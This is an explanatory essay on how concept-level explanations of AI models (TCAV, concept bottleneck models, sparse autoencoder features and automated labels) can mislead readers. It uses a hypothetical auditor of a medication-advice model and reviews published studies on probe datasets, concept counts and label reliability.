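# How concept-level explanations of AI models mislead the people who read them

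## What concept-level explanations are and where a reader can go wrong

A concept-level explanation describes what an AI model does in human terms, such as "attends to wheels" or "is cautious about medication", rather than in terms of single inputs, pixels or words. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make AI models understandable to people, first built such explanations mostly for image classifiers and now build them for large language models too. These explanations are appealing because one short phrase can stand for thousands of cases, but this also causes trouble because readers cannot tell from the phrase alone which cases it covers.

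Suppose a company runs a language model that answers questions about medication, such as whether two drugs can be taken together, what to do about a missed dose, or how much syrup to give a child. An auditor studies 10,000 of its answers and writes in her report that the model "is cautious about medication". A hospital manager reads that sentence and has to decide whether patients may use the model.

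The explanation saves the reader from having to read 10,000 answers. It also lets him guess that, when asked a new question, the model will probably warn, hedge or send the patient to a pharmacist. And he can repeat the finding to a colleague in conversation, which he could not do with a spreadsheet.

He also loses a lot of information. "Cautious" could mean that the model refuses to name a dose, names one with a warning, or tells everybody to see a doctor, and these are very different answers for a parent at two in the morning. He can't tell from the word how often the model is cautious, or whether it is more cautious when the danger is greater. A model that attaches the same warning to vitamin C and to a blood thinner is cautious in a sense, but not in a very useful way. Suppose also that a small group of the 10,000 answers, all about children's doses, give a figure immediately with no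 warning. The auditor's sentence would still be a fair summary of the rest, and if she read only a sample, she may not have seen any answers from that group.

An exception, or outlier, is a case that readers take the concept to cover but in which the model behaves differently. An explanation's specificity is how narrowly it describes the cases where it is true. For example, "warns about interactions when a question names two drugs" is more specific than "is cautious".

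### Internal activity, features and concepts

The auditor used only the model's answers, but many other explanations start from what happens inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers, the model's internal activity, change with every input, and any one of them may mean nothing to a person.

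One can treat such a list as a point in a space with many dimensions. Much current research relies on what *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) calls the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a meaningful property as a direction in that space. The related superposition hypothesis is that networks have more of these directions than the space has dimensions, with the directions almost perpendicular to one another. A feature is a direction in the internal activity that researchers treat as standing for one concept. The concept is their interpretation of the direction, which is itself a fact about the network.

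In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe an interpretation as a function between two spaces. The model's state is in a space whose axes are pixels and activations, and the function maps it to a space whose axes are the concepts people think in. They concede that the function need not be perfect and cannot cover every concept people have.

Researchers do not agree on what a concept is. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) collects several definitions, including a notion that can be described in natural language, a meaningful region of an image, and a human-interpretable property of the input that is important for the model's decision. Only the last of these rules out properties that the model ignores, so under the looser definitions someone still has to test whether a concept matters to the model's decision. In the looser,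 more practical sense, a concept is a human-understandable property that someone uses to group many individual cases in order to explain a model. A concept label is the word, phrase or set of example images that identifies the concept for a reader.

### The main forms

The oldest of the current methods tests concepts that a person has named in advance. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, Kim and colleagues take photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, run both through the network, and record the internal activity at one layer. Labelled examples that serve to connect internal activity to named concepts form a probe dataset. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets, and the arrow perpendicular to its boundary becomes the direction for "striped". For each zebra image x they compute

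$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where f(x) is the internal activity, h turns that activity into the network's score for "zebra", and v is the striped direction. S(x) is positive if a small push towards stripes would raise the zebra score. The final number, the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. Any heap of pictures yields some direction, even a random heap, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

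This works only for concepts that somebody thought to test. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, extract concepts from the data instead. Their method cuts the images of one class into segments at three resolutions, feeds each segment to the network, clusters segments that produce similar activity, removes outliers and scores each remaining cluster with TCAV. For police vans, the important clusters included the tyre and the police logo. For basketball, the top concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, which is understandable, since 48 of the 50 training images they inspected had a jersey in them. However, the method doesn't name the clusters. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) points out that methods of this kind leave people to work out what each concept is.

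A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict a set of human-specified concepts and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. For knee x-rays, the network estimates ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and uses them to predict the severity of the arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one value, and the predicted severity changes with it. The constraint did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but on photographs of 200 bird species the best bottleneck variant got 19.9% wrong, against 17.5% for an ordinary network.

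For language models the best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. In the version of Templeton and colleagues, the activity x becomes approximately

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each d_i is a feature's direction, f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the reconstruction and the total amount of feature activity, which pushes most of the f_i to zero. They applied this to Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. In all of their autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activity, so that up to 35% of it escaped the description altogether.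 Training supplies no names here either. A person or another language model looks at the inputs on which a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common, a step that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) singles out as both the slowest and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

The auditor's sentence belongs to a looser family of explanations, which describe a model's behaviour with trait words such as "cautious", "sycophantic" or "evil". Such a word may be based only on the model's answers, but researchers can also tie it to a direction in the model's internal activity. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they start with a plain-language description of the trait, record internal activity for answers that show the trait and answers that do not, and subtract one set's average activity from the other's.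 Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports such directions for evil, sycophancy and the propensity to hallucinate. Traits in language models are less stable than these words suggest, however, and *Persona vectors* calls them "highly fluid and liable to change unexpectedly".

### The case for concepts

Proponents of concept-level explanations usually begin with the heatmap, or saliency map, which they want to replace. It colours each pixel of an image by its influence on the output. Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that heatmaps show where a model attends but not what it recognises there. If the front of a police van lights up, the cause could be the logo, the tyre or the paint, and a concept-level explanation is supposed to identify which.

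Kim and colleagues add two complaints about heatmaps. First, each heatmap explains only one picture, so a reader who sees bright ears on one cat can't tell how much ears matter for cats in general without checking the pictures one by one. (An explanation of a single case is called local, and an explanation of the model or a whole class of inputs is called global.) Second, the reader can't ask a question of her own, such as whether the model is using gender. People also easily read their own expectations into heatmaps. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looked at identical pixel-level explanations and confidently found support for contradictory conclusions.

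The other argument for concept-level explanations is that they match how people think. Human reasoning often works by loosely grouping similar examples, and *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) gives this as the reason to explain models in the same way. The argument is convincing, since radiologists talk to one another about bone spurs and birders about wing colour, rather than about pixels.

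Still, both arguments are about what people can read, and neither shows that the network's own computation divides up the same way. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) repeat a list of principles for explanations, which include being sound without over-simplifying, being as complete as possible, and not overwhelming the user. They acknowledge that the principles conflict and that no general method satisfies all of them. Concept-level explanations do very well at not overwhelming the user, but they tend to be less sound and less complete as a result.

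### From a case to an action

Four steps lead from the 10,000 answers to the manager's decision, and each can fail even when the others are sound. The auditor groups cases under a concept, then labels the concept. The manager reads the label and forms a belief about the model, then acts on that belief.

Grouping fails when it joins unlike cases or drops the exceptions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted a model's evil-sounding text into four kinds: harm as a means to an end, attacks on people after a challenge, harm in the name of a moral ideal, and harm for pleasure. Attacks after a challenge and idealistic harm were rare, which a reader couldn't tell from the word "evil" alone. Some methods drop exceptions on purpose. The clustering method of Ghorbani and colleagues discards a patch of grass that appears in only one police-van image. Koh and colleagues cleaned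 up noisy bird annotations by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as black-winged. Both choices are sensible for their purpose, but someone who later reads "black wings" won't learn that there were any exceptions.

Whether it is a mistake for a concept to leave out detail depends on which detail is missing, and readers can rarely tell that from the label. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, gives the example of a model that classifies a scene as dangerous because children are playing football next to a railway line. A concept that shows children playing various games next to the tracks leaves out only the type of game, which is harmless, but one that shows children playing football elsewhere leaves out the railway line, the only thing that made the scene dangerous.

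Labelling fails when the grouping is real but the words do not fit it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the concern that naming a feature from its strongest examples can give a false sense of security, and says the bridge is irrelevant most of the time that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes a feature whose automatic label looked somewhat inaccurate on inspection, because the feature seemed to respond to verbs that take a body part as an argument. A label can be tested by how well it predicts the feature's activity, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that this test cannot separate a label that captures what the feature does from one that captures something correlated with it. For example, the medication model might be responding to alarming words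 such as "overdose" and "bleeding" rather than to medication. "Cautious about medication" would then predict its answers well when those words appeared, but not when a worried parent asked about medication calmly, without using them.

Errors in grouping and labelling make an explanation false, however carefully anyone reads it. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Kumar and Ahuja measure it with a surrogate, a simple calculation that predicts the model's output from the explanation alone. The explanation is completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the output on every input. They want the surrogate to be simple because it stands for the mental step that a reader must take from the explanation to the output. By their measure, many visually compelling sets of discovered concepts are not faithful. Building concepts into the model does not guarantee a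 faithful explanation either. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the concepts in such models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. If that holds for the knee model, its "bone spur" value does not tell a reader whether the knee has a bone spur.

A true explanation can still mislead its reader. A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes means that a push towards stripes would raise the zebra score in nine images out of ten. A reader could easily take it to mean that stripes make up 90% of the decision, but the score reflects only the direction of each effect, not its size. A feature labelled "deception" can also be misread. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and the feature's existence does not show which of them applies. The manager would make a similar mistake by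 taking "cautious" to mean "safe" or "accurate".

The children's doses are hard to classify as either kind of error. "The model is cautious about medication" is true as a generalisation but false as a claim about every answer. If the auditor meant the generalisation and the manager took it to cover every answer, he misread a true sentence. If her report invited that reading, she wrote a false one. The wording alone may not be enough to tell who is at fault.

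One way to examine a reader's belief is to ask the reader to predict the model's output. Simulatability is how well a person who has the explanation can do this. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), an interview study of 22 practitioners who explain models at work, cites earlier results suggesting that simpler and more transparent models do not necessarily help people build better mental models. Simulatability and faithfulness don't always go together. A complete list of active features might be quite faithful but help nobody predict anything, while "cautious about medication" would let the manager predict most answers correctly, but not those about children's doses.

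The last step is from belief to action. Trust is an attitude towards the model, while reliance is acting on its output. Over-reliance is following the output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is ignoring it when it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system's advice over one's own evidence. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling, and that trust does not translate directly into reliance, because saving time, workload and the wish to avoid risk also affect what people do. A nurse at the end of a double shift may follow an answer that she half distrusts. A pharmacist who thinks highly of the model may still look up every dose because the hospital's rules require it. To find out how the word "cautious" has affected his staff's behaviour,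 the manager has to observe what they do when the model gives the wrong dose for a child, because a questionnaire would measure only their trust.

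## Choosing the concepts and how general they should be

Before the auditor can describe the medication model, she has to decide which properties of the questions to track. Each property she leaves out makes some questions look alike even though the model treats them differently. This sets a lower limit on the errors in her account, which she can calculate.

### The smallest possible error

Suppose she keeps two concepts, "names a medicine" and "asks about a dose", and uses them to predict whether the model will attach a warning. One hundred questions have both properties, and the model attaches a warning to 85 of its answers. A reader who knows only the concept values can't tell these questions apart, so he has to make the same prediction for all of them. His best choice is to predict a warning, which is wrong 15 times. A more complex rule based on the same two concepts can't do better.

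The argument applies to every combination of concept values. Let a_c be the number of inputs with combination c for which the model says yes, b_c the number for which it says no, and N the total number of inputs. The smallest possible share of errors is then

$$E_{\min} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\min(a_c,\, b_c)$$

If the model has more than two possible outputs, the best anyone can do is predict the most common output for each combination and get the rest wrong. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) proves a version of this for lists of if-then rules and calls it the equivalent points bound. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) uses the bound to narrow the search for good decision trees. Both papers count errors against the correct labels in a dataset, but the arithmetic is the same when an auditor counts them against the model's outputs.

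Adding a concept splits each group of inputs. Suppose "concerns a child" divides the 100 questions into 80 about adults, where the model warns 78 times, and 20 about children, where it warns 7 times. A reader who now predicts a warning for adults and none for children makes 2 + 7 = 9 errors instead of 15. A new concept can never raise the minimum number of errors, since the reader can ignore it, but it lowers the minimum only if it changes the best guess for some of the inputs. If the model had warned in 74 of the 80 adult cases and 11 of the 20 child cases, the best guess would be "warns" for both groups and the minimum would still be 15. Yet the warning rate would be 92.5% for adults and 55% for children, a difference a parent would want to know about. Because the minimum can miss such differences, the auditor should also look at the warning rate in each group.

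She can also lower the minimum too easily by adding concepts. Sixteen yes-or-no concepts have 65,536 possible combinations, over six times the number of answers she has. With enough concepts, nearly every question is in a group of its own, and the minimum on her sample falls to zero even though she has learned nothing about the next question, so she needs to check it on fresh answers.

The limit also depends on how she records the concepts. A graded score, such as 0.74 for "asks about a dose", can separate questions that a plain yes would merge. *Concept frustration* (2026) calculates the best accuracy possible with a set of known concepts in a simplified mathematical model. That accuracy falls as the part of the unknown signal that can't be recovered from the known concepts grows. A missing concept therefore lowers accuracy less if a known concept can stand in for it.

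Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, made a related estimate on real data, the 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species used in most work on concept bottleneck models. They trained classifiers only on the concepts that a human annotator had marked for each photograph. The best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is over 70%. They don't treat 37.5% as a strict upper limit, because only one person annotated each photograph and a network may detect degrees of evidence that a yes-or-no label doesn't record. Still, the gap is large enough to raise the question of where the rest of the accuracy comes from.

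Koh and colleagues' majority vote on the bird labels may be part of the answer. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the annotators' judgements of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, and in 84% when they kept only the judgements the annotators were surest of. Some concepts weren't visible in the picture, some varied with sex or plumage, and some annotations were wrong. The vote also gives each species its own combination of values, so a network that recognises the species can get every concept "right" without using information from the beak or the wing. The minimum error is then zero, but only because the concept labels already identify the species.

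### How the probe dataset changes the explanation

Most people who explain a model take their list of concepts from a labelled dataset rather than writing their own. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters. They explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with each of two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

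They began with a simple method that predicts the network's output from the concepts labelled in each image. With ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. The explanation for "corn field" included dogs only with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and that difference probably explains the result better than anything in the network does.

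Other methods did no better. NetDissect names single neurons by finding the concept whose image regions best match each neuron's activity. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names from the two datasets (the paper's appendix counts 69). Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both of their named concepts, so a strong response to both explains few of the differences.

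TCAV represents a concept as an arrow in the model's internal activity, and its scores depend directly on where that arrow points. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the arrows learned from two different datasets. The average cosine similarity was 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet each arrow usually detected its concept well on its own dataset, so someone who checked only that would have missed the disagreement.

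Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how well, at best, any explanation based on a given probe dataset could reproduce a network's predictions. They kept the network's own features and retrained only its last layer on the probe images to match the original predictions. The retrained network matched 63.7% of them with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. The figure was 89.3% for a concept bottleneck model on bird photographs, whose probe images resemble its training images. They recommend probe images similar to the model's training data, but acknowledge that few large datasets have concept labels. The auditor has the same problem if pharmacists wrote all her labelled questions, because frightened parents word their questions differently.

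### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet, shower and bathtub" suggests that the network first detects these objects and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether that order is plausible. They trained simple classifiers on a network's features to detect each concept, and scored them with normalised average precision, a measure of detection that adjusts for how rare each thing is. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while toilet scored 39.9%, shower 18.8% and bathtub 11.1%. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in the probe dataset and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

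If bathrooms are much easier to detect than bathtubs, the network probably doesn't depend on bathtubs to recognise bathrooms. A method that looks for correlations can still list the bathtub as a reason, simply because the two occur together. The difference in difficulty is a good reason to suspect such an explanation, but it isn't proof, since a simple classifier with few examples can fail to find something that the network does represent. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, but add that passing this test doesn't make an explanation correct.

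### How many concepts people can use

The researchers ran a human study to find out how many concepts a reader can handle. One of their explanations for "bedroom" was a weighted sum of 37 concepts, starting with +4.2 for a bed and −1.5 for a coffee table and ending with weights of 0.1. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each participant looked at a photograph, ticked the concepts in it, saw the resulting scores for four scenes and guessed which one the model had predicted. A separate group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

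| Explanation | Participants | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | 11.6 s | none to tick | 60.0% |

People who had more concepts to tick took longer and missed more of them, but their accuracy hardly changed (chance would be 25%). The advantage of 8 concepts over example images was 4.8 percentage points, which could easily be luck, given standard deviations of 24 and 30 points and 25 people in each group. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated accuracy for concepts from the participants' ticks, taking the scene with the highest score as the prediction. These figures therefore measure how well people spotted the objects, and are weak evidence of whether people understood the model. The test was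 also easier because it included only photographs for which the explanation gave the right answer, so anyone who ticked every box correctly would have got full marks.

Participants then saw charts of how many of the model's predictions were matched by explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and chose which explanation they preferred. Explanations with more concepts matched more predictions, but 28% of participants chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64.

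Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude from the drop in recognition and these preferences that explanations should use at most 32 concepts. The evidence for that particular number is thin, because no group worked with 64 concepts, performance didn't change notably at 32, and most of the drop in recognition came between 8 and 16. The participants also had to tick every concept themselves, which a reader of a finished report doesn't have to do. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that a developer hunting for a bug might accept a longer list than the public would. It is safer to treat 32 as the number these participants were willing to accept than as a limit of the human mind. The methods the researchers examined use far more, with 112 concepts for the bird model and 1,197 for NetDissect.

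### Broad concepts, narrow concepts and ways around the choice

The auditor could replace the broad concept "cautious" with narrower ones that separate children's doses from adult doses. But she would need one for children, one for pregnancy, one for pairs of drugs and so on, and would soon have more concepts than the manager will read.

The form of the concepts matters as well as their number. A later paper, *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023), fixed the number at 16 or 32 and compared yes-or-no values with unrestricted scores, which are harder to read. When the explanation had to match all of a network's output probabilities, the average gap for a network that separates indoor from outdoor scenes was 4.20 with yes-or-no values and 0.93 with scores. For a network that sorts scenes into 16 groups, the gaps were 2.95 and 1.26. The trade-off wasn't perfectly regular, since concept probabilities,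 which should fall in between, had the largest gap on the indoor-outdoor network, 6.79.

One solution, proposed in *UFO*, is to give developers the explanation that matches the model more closely and the public the more readable one. But the two can name mostly different concepts, so the readable version isn't a summary of the other. When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the ten most important concepts for each kind of scene across their settings, the typical overlap was one or two. Even with yes-or-no values throughout, the top concepts for "bedroom" changed from bed, building and pillow to cap, buffet and saucepan when the explanation had to match only the predicted class. A developer and a hospital manager given two such explanations would struggle to discuss the same model. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test the two versions on developers or the public.

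Hierarchies would avoid this if the short version were contained in the long one. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) orders concepts and groups them into nested sets, so that each larger set contains the smaller ones. Its mathematical analysis shows that a person correcting the model's concepts can expect to deal with fewer than the full number. This is evidence that nesting reduces effort, but not that it improves understanding. The nesting also differs from what most people mean by a hierarchy, because a larger set adds concepts to the list without dividing "cautious" into "refuses to name a dose" and "names a dose with a warning".

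Detail on demand has more experimental support. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pool of features from a sparse autoencoder and an ordinary black-box classifier. Each round finds the inputs on which the current concepts reproduce the classifier worst, then adds the feature that best accounts for the difference. This is a practical version of splitting a group to lower the minimum error. The final model is then trained to work with any number of concepts from the start of the list, so it can stop once it is confident. The model needed two concepts for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, but 14 to reach 95% confidence on a polar bear.

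On news articles, about 94 concepts gave 90.36% accuracy, compared with 90.42% for a simple classifier with 31,477. On three of the six image datasets, 27 or fewer concepts were enough to reach 90% of the model's full accuracy. The skin lesion dataset needed many more, with 135 concepts to reach 90% and more than twice as many to reach 98%. A doctor reading that model would face well over 32 concepts, and medicine is one of the fields where people most want explanations.

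Stammer and colleagues measured accuracy and the consistency of the concepts, but not what readers learned from them. Their stopping rule also depends on the model's confidence, which may not match the reader's need for detail. If the medication model confidently gives a child's dose with no warning, the rule would treat the question as easy and show the manager very little detail.

### Measuring how general an explanation is

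Auditors can measure generality with two kinds of explanation defined in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026). An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction when the auditor erases all the others from the model's internal activity. For one group of ship images, "harbour" alone was enough. A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. Neither set contains superfluous concepts.

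In symbols, let z be the internal activity for an image, C the whole vocabulary, z_X the activity after erasing every concept outside the set X, and g the part of the network that turns activity into a class. If the original prediction is k, then X is

$$\text{abductive if } g(z_X) = k, \qquad \text{contrastive if } g(z_{C\setminus X}) \neq k$$

provided that no smaller set inside X would do. These short tests rest on an assumption: restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from k. Without it, one would have to try every combination of the remaining concepts, which is hopeless for vocabularies of 150 to 300. Canizales and colleagues report experiments that support the assumption.

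They then measure each explanation's individual coverage, which is the share of images in a chosen group, such as correctly classified cats or trucks mistaken for something else, for which the explanation holds. In each of the four groups they report in detail, at least one of their erasure methods found five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones. This is partly to be expected, since a longer explanation holds for an image only if every concept in it is necessary there. Besides the few general explanations, there were many that each applied to only a handful of images, and an auditor would look among these for something like the children's doses.

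To find out whether the general explanations were accidents of the sample, Canizales and colleagues split each group in half and compared the K most frequent explanations from the two halves, A and B:

$$\text{Generalizability@}K = \frac{|\mathrm{Top}_K(A) \cap \mathrm{Top}_K(B)|}{|\mathrm{Top}_K(A) \cup \mathrm{Top}_K(B)|}$$

A score of 1 means identical lists, and 0 means nothing in common. The lists were stable in most cases for K up to 5. The measure penalizes long explanations, because it treats two sets that differ by a single concept as completely different. High coverage could also mean that an explanation is so vague it fits anything, so the researchers mixed several groups and measured coverage again. It fell sharply, which suggests the explanations were specific to their groups.

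Full coverage applies only to the images the method could handle, however. Canizales and colleagues left out images whose prediction changed during the erasure procedure even when they kept every concept. Many different explanations can also be sufficient for the same prediction. One combination of their algorithms found an average of about 548 abductive explanations for each correctly classified car. Some of the most general explanations were odd. For one model's ship images, a set in the top five by coverage consisted of boat, sausage, wreck and sea, and "sausage" could appear only because it was in the vocabulary.

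### What to record

The auditor should therefore list every concept she considered, including those she dropped, and say where the list came from. If "concerns a child" was never on the list, its absence from the report doesn't mean that age makes no difference. For the probe dataset, she should say who wrote the questions, who labelled them, how often each concept occurs, and whether the labels describe single answers or a majority. Repeating the analysis with a second probe dataset would show her which findings still hold.

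She should report the number of concepts and the remaining error, ideally for lists of several lengths. If the manager knows that an account with four concepts is wrong on 12% of new answers and one with nine is wrong on 7%, he can decide whether the five extra concepts are worth his time. Finally, she has to say which inputs the account covers and how many she excluded. If she studied single questions in English and left out 600 answers because nobody could agree on their labels, the manager needs to know this before a parent types a follow-up question in Spanish.

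## Writing concept labels and checking what they cover

So far the auditor has chosen her own concepts. If she instead trains a sparse autoencoder on the medication model, she gets thousands of unnamed features. That is too many to label by hand, so researchers usually have another language model write the labels.

### How a feature gets its label

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) traces the standard procedure for writing and testing labels to 2023 work by Bills and colleagues on single neurons. The auditor runs a large body of text through the model, and a language model writes the label from the passages on which the feature is most active. She then tests the label by giving a language model only the label and a new passage and having it guess whether the feature is active on that passage. The label scores well if the guesses are right.

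Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, labelled concepts in a medical search system at the company Doctolib. The system turns each question and each passage into a list of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these lists. For each feature, they collected the five passages and five questions that activated it most strongly, plus two passages that did not activate it. MedGemma, a small medical language model, then wrote a topic, a description of one or two sentences and up to ten keywords. It labelled feature 2177 "bone" and described it as reacting to texts about bone tissue, bone cells, regeneration and remodelling.

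To test a label, they gave it to MedGemma with up to three new passages on which the feature was strongly active and three on which it was inactive, and asked how likely the feature was to be active on each. They excluded passages from any article that had supplied examples for the label. The average correlation between these probabilities and the feature's actual activity (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.44 on the collection the labels came from and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other medical collections. The labels give some information about new text, but a reader who relied on a typical one would often be wrong.

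Another option is to show the reader the examples themselves instead of a label. In the medical study this worked worse than a label, with a correlation of 0.31 on the original collection. But Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for image features in *From Activation to Intervention*. They showed a language model two similar pictures and asked which one activated a feature more. On one set of bird photographs, it was right 62.8% of the time with a written label and 66.3% with the top example images (guessing would give 50%). The pictures may have worked better because small differences in plumage are hard to put into words. The larger model that Gu and colleagues used may also have been better than MedGemma at comparing examples.

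### Why the strongest examples mislead

The procedure assumes that the passages that activate a feature most strongly are typical of what it responds to. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that researchers rarely check this assumption, and that looking at such examples can work like a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the assumption can fail badly.

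The last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each position in the list as a neuron. When they ran questions from the website Quora through the model, the ones that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Anyone who saw only these questions would have labelled the neuron "song titles". But when the researchers ran sentences from Wikipedia through the same model, the top examples were about historical events and began with a date. When they used sentences from novels, the top examples were about people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

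To see how common this was, the researchers assembled sets of ten sentences and had two annotators look for a pattern in each. Some sets were the top examples for a neuron. Others were the top examples for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, one that nobody had reason to think was meaningful. The rest were sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random ones.

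| Ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The samples are small, but the random directions did at least as well as the neurons. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore no evidence that a direction represents anything in particular in the network. In the bottom row, at least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, and a person working alone would have found one in about a third of them. Annotators also differed a lot. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25. Automated labelling asks a language model for a common theme, and the model will probably name one even when the theme is a coincidence.

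Bolukbasi and colleagues explain why random directions seem meaningful by the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours and have something in common, even though the direction doesn't represent it. Each dataset also occupies its own part of the space, so the farthest sentences in a given direction can be questions about songs in one dataset and dates in another. Annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the study's four datasets.

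A few odd sentences also recur among the top examples for many directions. One Quora question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 directions. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of all the top-ten places. But these outliers don't explain the whole effect, which persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10%.

BERT may still have meaningful directions. The researchers also checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activity increased. Within a single dataset, this was true for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they tested. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce. So some of the patterns are general, but most that look convincing in one dataset don't hold across all four.

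### The same problem in sparse autoencoders

Labels for BERT's neurons are easy to fault because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly to find directions that respond to fewer unrelated things, so labels for those features might be more reliable.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues that is close to a modern version of the random-direction test. They trained sparse autoencoders on real language-model activity but kept part of each autoencoder at or close to its random starting values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 on automated labelling, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. Because the restricted versions reached 0.87 almost without learning the directions, a label score that high is not strong evidence that an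 autoencoder has discovered the model's concepts.

The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the rest of each autoencoder still learned from the data, so its features were not purely random. Shi and colleagues also point out that another test, based on controlling the model's behaviour through the features, did separate a random version from trained ones. They cite an audit that put the labelling score's signal-to-noise ratio at 1.8, too low to choose reliably between similar autoencoders on one run. A difference of 0.03 is therefore hard to interpret in either direction, and the control's high score is the more important result.

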